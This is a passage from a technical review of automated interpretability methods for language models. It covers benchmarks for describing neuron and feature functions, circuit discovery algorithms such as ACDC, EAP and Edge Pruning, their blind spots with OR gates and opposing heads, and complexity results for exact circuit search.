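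Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia on 120 features from three models. A language model wrote new sentences from the explanations, and the share that strongly activated the feature was 0.28 higher on average with SAGE's explanations. The correlation between predicted and real activations was only 0.07 higher. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains why such scores can diverge. Descriptions that are too broad score poorly when used to write new examples, while those that are too narrow score poorly when used to recognise existing ones. SAGE's gain therefore seems to come mostly from removing wrong cases, and less from finding missing ones.

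### Why nobody can say what share was searched

La Rosa and Gilpin's beam search scores about one in every 290,000 formulas in its space. For hypotheses written as sentences, a similar fraction would not measure how thorough the search was. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 strings of ten words, but nearly all are nonsense and many of the rest mean the same thing.

A program also can't prove that an untested sentence would score badly. Pixel counts put an upper limit on the IoU of a formula and its extensions, but a sentence's score depends on how a second language model interprets it, and adding one word may raise or lower that score. Without such a limit, the program can't soundly prune the search or prove that it is finished.

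Researchers can ask a language model for more hypotheses and see whether the best score still rises. With 5, 10 and 15 initial hypotheses, SAGE's average correlation was 0.648, 0.664 and 0.667. This levelling off suggests that the same model would generate few new hypotheses for these features. A different model or a person might still find a better explanation.

A larger budget for experiments sometimes helps more. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, to explain 25 features. Their score combines the share of predicted texts that activate the feature with the share of near misses that don't. Lifting a limit on computation raised the score from 84% to 94% and token use from 3.1 to 13.3 million per feature. Their own agent, DAFI, reached 91% on a larger set of features with 0.76 million tokens per feature, so a better procedure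 can avoid most of that token use.

These comparisons can show that an earlier search missed something, but not how much is still missing. To measure that, researchers need functions whose correct descriptions they already know. They can hide those descriptions from the explainer and calculate the share of functions it recovers. This share is also called recall, though it is a share of whole functions rather than of the firing pictures that one description covers.

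### Recall on functions with known answers

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 such functions. Half are numeric, such as ax + b, and most of the others transform strings, such as by reversing them. A smaller group measures how closely a word relates to a category, or looks up a fact, such as a country's capital. The agent can't see the code. It chooses inputs, observes the outputs and eventually describes the function.

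For numeric and string functions, the agent also writes code, which the benchmark runs on test inputs. To check a description in words, a language model reads it and picks which of three examples belongs to the function, so guessing gives 33%. These are the success rates for GPT-4, the best model tested:

| Functions | Test | Agent chooses inputs | Fixed examples only | Examples, then experiments |
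|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Code | 33% | – | – |
| Strings | Code | 23% | – | – |
| Strings | Description | 82% | – | – |
| Categories | Description | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Facts | Description | 78% | 74% | 92% |

Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the best agent fails to describe 48% of the functions adequately. That figure depends heavily on the test. On string functions, the agent scores 23% when its code is tested and 82% when its verbal descriptions are tested, because the test of descriptions accepts vague or slightly wrong answers. Guessing also raises the score. If the judge guesses whenever a description is useless, a score of 56% on categories means that only about a third of the descriptions were informative.

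The agents tended to describe a function's overall behaviour and miss local details. Some functions return a country's capital except in one region, where they return "undefined". Only two of the ten test questions come from that region, so a description that omits the exception can still pass the other eight. Some numeric functions return noise on an interval 5 to 20 units long, within a test range of 256. If an agent tries ten random inputs, the chance that all ten miss an interval of length 10 is (1 − 10/256)^10, or about 67%. With 50 inputs, the chance is still about 14%. The GPT-4 agent averaged about four interactions with each function.

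Models have improved a lot since 2023, and current ones would probably do much better, especially at writing code. But even a stronger model has to try an input inside the interval to discover it.

Other tests with planted answers give different figures, partly because they are easier. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, a method that summarises the phrases a function responds to most strongly. It recovered 88% of planted descriptions, and about 67% when researchers restricted its texts or added a lot of noise. Atkinson and Feucht point out that its texts came from the same dataset as the planted descriptions, which may have inflated the results. Rott Shaham and colleagues made 85 artificial image neurons. Some respond to either of two concepts, and others respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges preferred MAIA's description to that of an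 older single-guess method 73% of the time, and to a human expert's 53% of the time. These percentages don't measure recall, because the better of two descriptions can still be wrong.

Recall on planted functions probably overestimates recall on real networks. Researchers have to describe a function before they can plant it, so these tests leave out functions that people have no words for.

Published analyses of real networks seem to be another source of known answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the parts of six circuits that people had already explained, including the "Mary" circuit in GPT-2 small. The agent made about 14 tool calls per part, including experiments, but matched the human explanations no better than a language model that received a fixed set of results and answered once.

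Haklay and colleagues also found that such comparisons are unreliable. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, could list heads of the "Mary" circuit and their roles from memory. Its accuracy dropped substantially when noise made up more than 70% of the experimental results, so it didn't rely on memory alone. Some of the human answers are also doubtful. The published label for one head in Pythia-160M is "previous-token head", but the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

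They therefore propose a test that needs no human answer. If an agent claims that two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. By this measure, human groupings beat the agent's average grouping on all five tasks tested. But the test checks only the groups, so an agent could pass by grouping the right heads even if it describes their job incorrectly.

### Where good explanations get lost

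The strongest activations are a biased sample. In 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne studied SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and reported that more than 98% of activations lie below the top ones and look much noisier. EleutherAI compared explanations written from the top examples with ones written from examples of every strength, and found that the explanations from top examples were narrower and scored worse. The test also used examples of every strength, so the difference in scores partly reflects how well each set of examples matched the test, but users would want explanations that hold at every strength. Sampling examples of every strength reduces the bias and takes almost no extra work.

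It is harder to stop language models from favouring familiar ideas. In FIND, agents tended to start with words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to *The New York Times* or to spiders. Adding ten examples, two of them relevant, raised success on categories from 56% to 89%. The agent could evidently describe many of these functions once it had relevant examples, so it had failed because of the inputs it chose. DAFI can avoid this by trying every token in the model's vocabulary in a short template such as "The …". It does not search explanations exhaustively, though, and it can miss features that need a longer context.

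Familiarity seems to affect descriptions as well. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged 19 of 50 single-guess explanations inadequate. One feature responds to tokens that end in "u", but its explanation mentioned "short substrings". They attribute the mistake to the model's difficulty with spelling patterns. "Ends in u" is easy to write, so the mistake didn't come from difficulty putting the pattern into words.

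Many features do more than one sentence can cover. Liu and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "cat" and makes words such as "cute" more likely in the output. Among the features for which they could reliably explain both inputs and outputs, 70.7% had different input and output meanings. Describing only the inputs leaves out such a feature's effect on the output. Keeping several hypotheses helps only if doing so can raise the score. Suppose a feature fires on cats and on legal Latin. To test the hypothesis "cats", DAFI would use texts about cats, which activate the feature, and near misses such as texts about dogs, which don't. The hypothesis would get full marks even though the test included no legal Latin.

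The evidence on anchoring, where later hypotheses stay close to the first, is suggestive but weaker. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built InterpAgent, which scores a first explanation and up to four revisions on seven measures. One measure is the difference in average activation between texts that should activate the feature and controls, in standard deviations. These are their hypotheses for one feature, slightly shortened:

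| Version | Hypothesis | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| First | Knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting | 0.00 |
| Revision 1 | French colloquial expressions in informal discussions of technology and troubleshooting | 2.24 |
| Revision 2 | Informal French, particularly about technology, troubleshooting and online communication | 2.53 |
| Revision 3 | Informal French, focusing on technology and troubleshooting | −0.72 |
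| Revision 4 | Informal French, focusing on technology | 1.39 |

The revisions add an important detail, French, but all of them keep technology, which may belong in the explanation or may be left over from the first guess. Informal French text about cooking would be a good test. The score differences are also very noisy, since revisions 1 and 3 mean almost the same thing but score 2.24 and −0.72.

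Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found that a revision ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model, and concluded that revising consistently improves on the first guess. But each first guess was ranked against four revisions, so a revision would rank first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. Claude 4 Sonnet's 83% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79% are close to that rate, and GPT-4o mini's 64% is well below it. Comparing four revisions with four fresh guesses made without access to the first would show whether revising helps and how strongly the first guess anchors the revisions.

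Parkhamchuk and Payne saw their agent refine bad hypotheses when it should have started again. In one run it rephrased an explanation 45 times for a gain of 2%, without further investigation. On 27 features it averaged 81.6%, slightly below the 83.8% of single guesses. Human experts averaged 67.6%, although they wrote their explanations to cover edge cases and weaker activations. For one feature, the experts listed "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59% on detection, while the automatic explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that Claude Haiku 4.5, the language model that did the scoring, had trouble applying detailed descriptions, though the experts may simply have been worse at the task. If the scoring was at fault, an agent that searches harder for a high score will move away from the more accurate explanation.

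### Ideas that no fixed vocabulary contains

A language model can propose ideas that no fixed vocabulary contains, and someone could argue that this advantage justifies these losses. For example, SAGE described a feature that fires on code for locking shared data in Python, C++ and Java, but not on "He turned the lock on the door." La Rosa and Gilpin's 1,198 visual concepts can't describe this feature.

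The advantage is in what the language can express, but a search can still fail to propose an explanation that is expressible, as with the tokens ending in "u". A user can check what a fixed vocabulary lacks, but nobody can list the sentences a language model would never propose. Sentences can also be vague. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests whether a neuron fires on all the texts that refer to the stated concept and on no others, which is hard to determine if the concept is vague. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the paper suggests that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations.

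A language model could propose 25 concepts for a neuron, and La Rosa and Gilpin's optimal search, which is fast with so few, could then find the best short combination of them. The search would still miss the right concept if the language model didn't propose it.

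## Removing one connection at a time in circuit discovery

Every candidate circuit is a subset of the network's connections, or edges. This makes circuits easier to list than descriptions of a neuron, which nobody can list completely, but there are still far too many circuits to test. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which gives 2^32,491 possible circuits, a number with 9,781 digits.

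Circuit discovery programs remove edges one at a time, rank them by estimated importance, or train a mask over them. Removal and ranking both evaluate each edge by the effect of changing it alone, so they can miss edges that can substitute for each other.

### How to remove an edge

All three kinds of search use an ordinary prompt and a corrupted one. For the "Mary" task, the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Alice", so little in the prompt favors "Mary" over "John".

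Each head or MLP receives the sum of what all earlier parts send it, so a program can corrupt one edge and leave the others alone. Let z be what part u sends on the current run and z′ what it sends on the corrupted prompt. Let i be 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for all others. Part v then receives

Σ [i · z + (1 − i) · z′], summed over all edges into v.

A run of the circuit is identical to the ordinary run if the circuit contains every edge, and to the corrupted run if it contains none. The usual score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the circuit's predictions and the whole network's. It is zero when their probabilities for the next word are identical, and it grows as those probabilities differ more.

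### Greedy removal

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a greedy search in the sense used so far.

1. Start with the whole network as the circuit, and choose a threshold τ.
2. Go through the parts of the network from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into the current part, corrupt that edge along with all the edges removed so far, and compute the KL divergence from the whole network.
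4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.
5. Return the edges that are left.

Each test runs the network once on the prompts, which is called a forward pass. Searching GPT-2 small therefore takes up to about 32,000 passes. One search on the "Mary" task took 8 minutes on a single graphics card, and searches that kept more than a tenth of the connections sometimes took several hours.

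ACDC often returns sensible circuits. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. For this task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. On the "Mary" task, with τ at 0.0575, it returned nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. Gao and Gao's twenty heads each carry at most 5% of the effect and together carry up to 92%. If the score were the share of the effect lost, a threshold of 6% would let a greedy search remove all twenty, one after another.

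The result can also depend on the order of the tests. Conmy and colleagues normally tested higher-numbered heads in a layer first, but on one task they got better circuits by starting with the lower-numbered ones. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so it should not affect which circuit the method finds.

The choice of replacement activations can matter even more. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on a small transformer compiled from a program that reverses lists, so they knew the right circuit. They scored how well ACDC separated the right edges from the wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect score. ACDC scored 1.00 when it replaced activations with zeros and 0.20 when it replaced them with activations from other inputs.

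### Ranking edges by their gradients

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid testing each edge. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the effect of corrupting an edge from u to v as

(z′ − z) · ∇L,

where L is a loss that measures how badly the network does the task and ∇L is its slope, or gradient, with respect to v's input. If corruption would change that input by 2 and the slope is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. One backward pass, the computation that ordinary training uses to get gradients, supplies the slopes for all edges at once. EAP therefore needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. It then keeps the k edges with the largest scores, ignoring their signs.

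On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates correlated weakly with the true effects (R² = 0.27) and overstated them about twofold. Even so, EAP's ranking of edges matched human-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. They recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain.

EAP fails when the slope is zero at the ordinary prompt but not further toward the corrupted one. This always happens with KL divergence, which is at its minimum of zero before anything has changed. To fix this, Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG, which averages the slopes over several blends of the two prompts. With the five blends they recommend, it takes about five times as much computation as EAP. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, though circuits built from exact effects were sometimes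 more faithful than either.

### Training a mask

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) give each edge an adjustable mask value. Training adjusts all the values together to keep the output close to the whole network's, with a penalty for keeping too many edges. Unlike ACDC, this search can undo an early step, but it may still miss the best mask.

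Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues report in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that Edge Pruning finds GPT-2 circuits with fewer than half as many edges as equally faithful ACDC or EAP circuits. The method has also worked on CodeLlama-13B, which is about 100 times larger than GPT-2 small, but this required 32 H100 graphics cards. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that EAP is faster on small datasets.

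| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Up to one per edge, about 32,000 for GPT-2 small | None |
| EAP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with five blends | About 6 | 5 |
| Edge Pruning | At least one per training step | One per training step |

A trained mask can also find a circuit that isn't there. Conmy and colleagues scrambled a network's weights so that it could no longer do its task, then searched the scrambled network for a subgraph that imitated the original. Subnetwork Probing, an older mask method, had some success, especially when it replaced activations with zeros. ACDC seems less prone to finding these false circuits.

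### What a one-edge test cannot see

Suppose part B receives input from A1 and A2, which are both 1 on the ordinary prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways B might combine them. In an AND gate, B fires only if both inputs are 1. In an OR gate, either input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately.

There are also two ways to test an edge. Noising starts from the ordinary run and corrupts the edge. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores the edge to its ordinary value. ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning use noising in their standard forms.

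| Gate | Formula for B | Both inputs ordinary | One corrupted | Both corrupted | Effect of noising one | Effect of denoising one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(A1 + A2 − 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | min(A1 + A2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | A1 + A2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Noising finds both inputs of the AND gate and of the additive gate. In the OR gate, corrupting A1 or A2 alone changes nothing, because the other is still active. EAP gives both edges a score of zero and drops them, leaving B with no input.

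ACDC does somewhat better because it keeps one of the two. If it tests A1 first, corrupting A1 has no effect, so ACDC removes the edge. B then depends on A2 alone, so corrupting A2 has a large effect and ACDC keeps it. If it tests A2 first, it keeps A1 instead. Edge Pruning also keeps one of the two, because the second adds to the size penalty without improving the output. The mask's starting values determine which one it keeps. Chen and colleagues confirmed all of this on a toy transformer with two heads.

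They tested EAP but not EAP-IG, which should do better here. If both inputs fade evenly as EAP-IG blends the prompts, A1 + A2 takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is 1 at the first two values and 0 at the other three, so averaging gives each edge a score of magnitude 0.4. The inputs to real OR gates may not fade this evenly.

Denoising finds both inputs of an OR gate but, unlike noising, misses the inputs of an AND gate, because restoring one does nothing while the other is still corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use this contrast in *How to use and interpret activation patching* to show that whether a test corrupts or restores activations can determine which parts of a circuit it finds.

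### Causes that hide behind other causes

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects the OR gate to an old problem in philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks hit it at the same time and break it. The bottle would have broken even if only one of them had thrown. A test that removes one cause at a time would therefore identify neither rock as a cause.

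In a related case, which philosophers call preemption, one cause keeps another from acting. The backup heads in GPT-2 small, for example, take over only when researchers ablate the main heads, so ablating a backup by itself has no effect. Mueller says that a simple ablation would still find the main head, but this is true only if the backup replaces it imperfectly. Backups are fairly easy to look for, because researchers can ablate the parts they have already found and search again. With an OR gate, however, testing single edges may not reveal any part to ablate first.

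Losing even a few edges from a circuit could matter, Mueller argues, because networks may store some kinds of computation redundantly more often than others. The search would then tend to miss those kinds, and its results would give a distorted picture of what the network does. Mueller doesn't show that this happens, and acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous redundancy of this sort in a large language model. When several parts of a network have the same effect, their contributions often add up, and noising can then find each of them.

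The most direct remedy is to corrupt edges in groups, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. A network with 1,000 edges has 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. At 100 tests a second, the pairs would take about 83 minutes and the triples 19 days. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs, which would take two months at the same rate. Testing pairs also isn't enough if three edges can replace one another, since corrupting any two leaves the third active. Mueller considers testing every combination intractable, and exact versions of the search are provably hard.

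More varied prompts can sometimes help. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political ones, both of which help the network predict the name of a country. On a narrow set of prompts, the two always fire together and look redundant. Prompts that contain only one kind of term would separate them, so there would be no need to test pairs.

### Noising and denoising together

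Chen and colleagues propose testing each edge in both directions and adding the effects, a remedy that takes much less compute. Every edge in the table above then scores at least 1. For ACDC, this means adding the increase in KL divergence from noising an edge to the increase from denoising it, and comparing the sum with the threshold. For EAP, it means adding the slopes at the ordinary and corrupted prompts. For Edge Pruning, the two objectives interfered with each other when one mask was trained on both, so Chen and colleagues train two masks and average them. Testing both directions roughly doubles the compute, however many edges there are.

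Comparing the two directions also shows which kind of gate an edge belongs to. An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an additive gate. This works only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it contains additive edges that the denoising circuit excluded only because of its smaller size, and these look like AND edges.

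Chen and colleagues sorted the edges that GPT-2 small uses for the "Mary" task into AND, OR and additive edges, then removed one or two edges from each receiving part. Removing two edges did little more damage than removing one for AND edges but much more for additive edges, and both results support the classification. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this is weaker evidence because noising had already failed to find those edges.

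They then compared the combined method with plain noising on three tasks: the "Mary" task, the task with years, and one in which the network must continue "Many girls insulted" with "themselves" rather than "herself". They used ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning to build circuits of six sizes, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit damaged the network's performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, so fewer alternative routes remained in the rest of the network. The gap was largest for EAP, which misses OR gates entirely.

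The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair differed. With 1,000 edges on the "Mary" task, the combined method reduced the average difference by about 22 edges for ACDC, 90 for Edge Pruning and 5 for EAP. The reduction was smallest for EAP because it always leaves out both inputs of an OR gate, while ACDC and Edge Pruning choose arbitrarily between them. The paper gives only these reductions, so we can't tell how much variation remains.

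Faithfulness hardly improved, except with EAP. Chen and colleagues admit that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones, and they describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. ACDC and Edge Pruning already keep one input to each OR gate, which is enough for faithfulness, so we shouldn't expect their faithfulness to improve. The extra edges matter to someone who wants to disable a behaviour or predict what the network will do when a part fails.

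The searches' omissions may also be fairly harmless in this example. When Chen and colleagues compared their gates with Wang and colleagues' circuit, the inputs to an OR gate almost always had the same role. For instance, several heads that detect the repeated name feed the same later head, and any one of them seems to be enough. ACDC would then keep one head with that role and lose some spare copies, while EAP could lose every head with that role. This is only one task in one small model, so it doesn't rule out the blind spot that Mueller worries about.

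The combined method can also miss parts of a circuit. Chen and colleagues' analysis assumes that the gate feeds the output directly. Suppose instead that the output needs "(A1 OR A2) AND A3". In the ordinary run, corrupting A1 changes nothing because A2 is active. In the corrupted run, restoring A1 changes nothing because A3 is still off. A1 therefore scores zero in both directions, and so does A2. A ranking drops both, and ACDC keeps at most one. Beam search has similar trouble finding formulas such as "(black OR blue) AND floor", because in both cases some parts are useful only in combination with others.

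### Parts that work against the behaviour

ACDC usually misses the heads Wang and colleagues found by hand that push the output away from "Mary". A common score for this task is the logit difference, which is the network's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". Removing one of these heads raises the score, so ACDC removes it at any threshold. Conmy and colleagues never recovered these heads when they used this score.

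KL divergence should be better, because it penalises a change in either direction. With this score, ACDC found the opposing heads, but only at very small thresholds. One such run, with τ = 0.00398 (about a fourteenth of the value that gave the nine-head circuit), kept 443 edges, including edges to several heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't documented. Conmy and colleagues regard these heads as extraneous, but they also warn that human-made circuits probably leave out important edges, so some of these heads may belong in the circuit.

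Lowering the threshold therefore finds the heads but makes the circuit much larger and harder to understand. EAP and EAP-IG partly avoid the problem by ignoring the sign of each estimate. Hanna and colleagues point out that keeping only the edges with the highest positive scores would give a circuit that does the task better but leaves out the parts that hurt performance.

### Parts that build an intermediate result

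A search that considers only the final output can also miss the steps that lead to an important part, because a cause can affect the next step in a chain without changing the final result. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards her and ducks. The boulder causes her to duck, and ducking saves her life, but she would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

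The practical example uses Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier circuit for this behaviour included an SAE feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no edges led into it, so the circuit did not show how the model recognises a sequence. Mueller reran the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. This search found features that detect particular numbers, which feed features for lists of numbers, which feed features for increasing sequences.

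Repeating the search for every part of a network would produce enormous circuits full of minor details. Mueller's new circuit already included features that respond to numbers in citations, which probably reflect the texts used more than the general ability to count. It makes more sense to repeat the search only for the few parts whose origin someone wants to understand.

### ACDC and EAP-IG at the same size

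Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC and EAP-IG on a copying task. The model reads a random sequence of words, then some other words, then the beginning of the sequence again, and has to supply the next word. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and gave both methods the same number of edges. In the four larger models, ACDC circuits kept 79 to 99% of the whole model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits kept 2 to 15%.

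The gap is very large, but part of it may come from how Bayat Makou and colleagues assembled the EAP-IG circuits. They took the highest-scoring edges, which don't always connect, and they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a coherent subgraph. An edge from a head is useless if the circuit contains none of that head's inputs, because the head then passes on corrupted information. Hanna and colleagues instead assemble circuits with a greedy procedure, which they found gives more faithful results than taking the top edges.

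They also compared the methods at circuit sizes that suited ACDC, since they had chosen its thresholds to balance size and faithfulness on this task. To keep even half of the model's accuracy, EAP-IG needed three to five times as many edges in the larger models, or 14 to 27% of the whole network. They note, however, that EAP-IG has the best average result on MIB, a benchmark with several tasks and models. The comparison is a good reason to distrust a list of top-scoring edges until someone has run it as a circuit. It doesn't show that EAP-IG's scores are bad, and repeating it with greedy assembly would be more informative.

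ACDC's advantage required considerable computation. Individual runs took from 80 seconds to 3.5 hours, and the whole project, including 75 circuits and the search for suitable thresholds, used about 736 GPU hours.

### Finding edges without corrupting anything

Costs rise further when the parts are SAE features. Two layers with 16,000 features each have 256 million possible edges between them. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose a method called CircuitLasso that needs neither corrupted runs nor backward passes. It runs the model once on each prompt, records the activations X, and looks for weights A that predict each part's activation from those of earlier parts. It minimises

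‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁.

As in SAE training, the λ term pushes most values to zero. Each nonzero weight becomes an edge in the circuit.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 16 synthetic cases with known circuits and on the "Mary" task. It recovered edges about as accurately as EAP and EAP-IG, in less time. But the regression becomes slow as the number of places in the model grows, and their analysis guarantees a speed advantage only when the prompts are long enough relative to that number.

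The method assumes that earlier parts affect later ones linearly and that influence follows the order of the layers. The order is built into a transformer, but the linear relationship is only an approximation. Yin and colleagues therefore say that they recover a skeleton of dependencies rather than the causal effect of each edge. If some part of the network always fires together with A1 but has no influence on B, regression can't be used to determine which of the two B responds to. Corrupting each of them would often show which one it is.

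Regression can still find some OR gates that noising misses. If A1 and A2 sometimes fire separately, B fires in both cases, and regression gives both edges a positive weight. If they always fire together with equal strength, weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 all predict B equally well and carry the same penalty, so regression has no basis for choosing between them. Edge Pruning has a similar problem with an OR gate.

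Unlike Edge Pruning, CircuitLasso doesn't train its circuits to reproduce the model's output, so anyone who uses it to explain a behaviour would still need to test the circuit's faithfulness separately. Yin and colleagues leave a comparison of the two methods to future work.

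## How hard exact circuit search is

Searches that remove or rank edges can miss parts of a circuit, and testing every combination of edges takes far too long. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the problem of finding the best circuit have no fast and exact algorithm, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. The proofs use complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they need.

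### What makes a problem hard

A huge number of candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard. Suppose someone wants to connect 20 towns by road as cheaply as possible. There are 20^18, or about 2.6 × 10^23, ways to connect them without a loop, but a greedy search that keeps adding the cheapest remaining road that doesn't close a loop is certain to find the cheapest one. So we can't conclude that finding the best circuit in GPT-2 small is hard just because there are 2^32,491 possible circuits.

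An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. For an input of size 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2^n steps, which is not polynomial, needs about 10^30. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some polynomial-time algorithm solves it. ACDC runs in polynomial time because it needs about one forward pass per edge. CircuitLasso does too. According to Yin and colleagues, the compute it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the model it covers.

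The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Sudoku is a familiar example, since checking a completed grid is much easier than filling it in. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. This conjecture is called P ≠ NP, where P is the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in polynomial time.

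Some NP-hard problems become manageable when a feature called a parameter is small. Suppose we want to find a circuit of 10 neurons in a network of 1,000. Testing every set of 10 takes about 2.6 × 10^23 tests. An algorithm that took 2^10 × 1,000 steps would need only about a million, because the number of steps grows exponentially only with the size of the circuit. Problems that have an algorithm of this second kind are called fixed-parameter tractable, and W[1]-hard problems have no such algorithm if another common conjecture is true.

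For some NP-hard problems, a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm can guarantee a solution close to the best one. A problem is inapproximable if no such algorithm exists.

### The smallest circuit that is enough

Adolfi and colleagues study MLPs, with single neurons as the parts. Their central problem takes a network M, an input x and a size limit u. The task is to find a circuit C of at most u neurons that gives the same output as M when the other neurons are removed, or to report that there is none. The circuit may have to match the network on one input or on all of them:

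One input: is there a C with |C| ≤ u such that C(x) = M(x)?

All inputs: is there a C with |C| ≤ u such that C(x) = M(x) for every x?

The one-input version is NP-complete. To prove that it is hard, Adolfi and colleagues disguise a famous NP-hard problem as a circuit search. The problem is to find k people at a party who all know each other. From a list of who knows whom, they build a network with four layers:

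1. One input neuron, which is on.
2. A neuron for each person, which fires if the input neuron does.
3. A neuron for each pair of acquaintances, which fires only if the neurons for both people fire.
4. An output neuron, which fires if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons fire.

For k = 3, the output needs three pair neurons. In a circuit of eight neurons, the input, the output and three pairs take up five, which leaves three for people. Three people can form three different pairs only if they all know each other, so an eight-neuron circuit exists exactly when the party contains such a trio. For a group of k people, the size limit is k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2, which is 212 neurons for a group of 20. An algorithm that always found small circuits quickly would therefore also solve the party problem quickly.

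This network has four layers no matter how many guests there are, so restricting the search to shallow networks doesn't make it tractable. Looking only for small circuits doesn't help either, because the party problem is W[1]-hard with k as the parameter. Circuit search is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the total number of neurons, but only because a program can then test every subset.

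The all-inputs version is harder still. A program can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once, but if each input has 100 bits, checking every possible input might take about 10^30 runs. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this version is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP that contains questions of the form "is there a circuit C such that, for every input x, …?"

Approximating the smallest circuit is also hard. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or let the user get arbitrarily close to the smallest size by allowing more time. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three weaker kinds of algorithm: one that is wrong in only a small number of cases, one that is right with high probability, and one that is always right and usually fast. "Small" here is relative to the exponentially many possible cases, so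 an algorithm that fails on one network in a thousand may still be possible. These results also rest on standard conjectures.

### Ablation, patching and backups

Someone who doesn't need the smallest circuit might ask a different question, such as which neurons a behaviour depends on. Most of these questions are also hard.

| Problem | Question | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | Can at most u neurons reproduce the output by themselves? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
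| Ablation | Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching | Can copying at most k activations from one run into others give them that run's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary circuit | Do some k or fewer neurons include at least one from every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness | Does the output stay the same whichever k or fewer neurons of a given group we remove? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

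The class coNP contains problems whose "no" answers are easy to check, whereas NP contains those whose "yes" answers are. Here, a "no" answer can be checked by removing a given set of neurons and confirming that the output changes.

All five problems stay hard for shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues also show that the first four are inapproximable in every sense they consider, but leave the question open for robustness. The difficulty comes from choosing neurons in combination. Finding the neurons that fire on every picture in one set and on none in another is easy, because a program can check each neuron separately.

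Of these problems, robustness is the most relevant to backups and OR gates, and it is tractable for small groups. A group of twenty heads, like Gao and Gao's, has about a million subsets to remove, which takes about three hours at 100 tests a second. A group of 40 would take almost 350 years. An exact test for backups is therefore practical only once someone has found a short list of candidates by other means.

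### A circuit that ten tests can find

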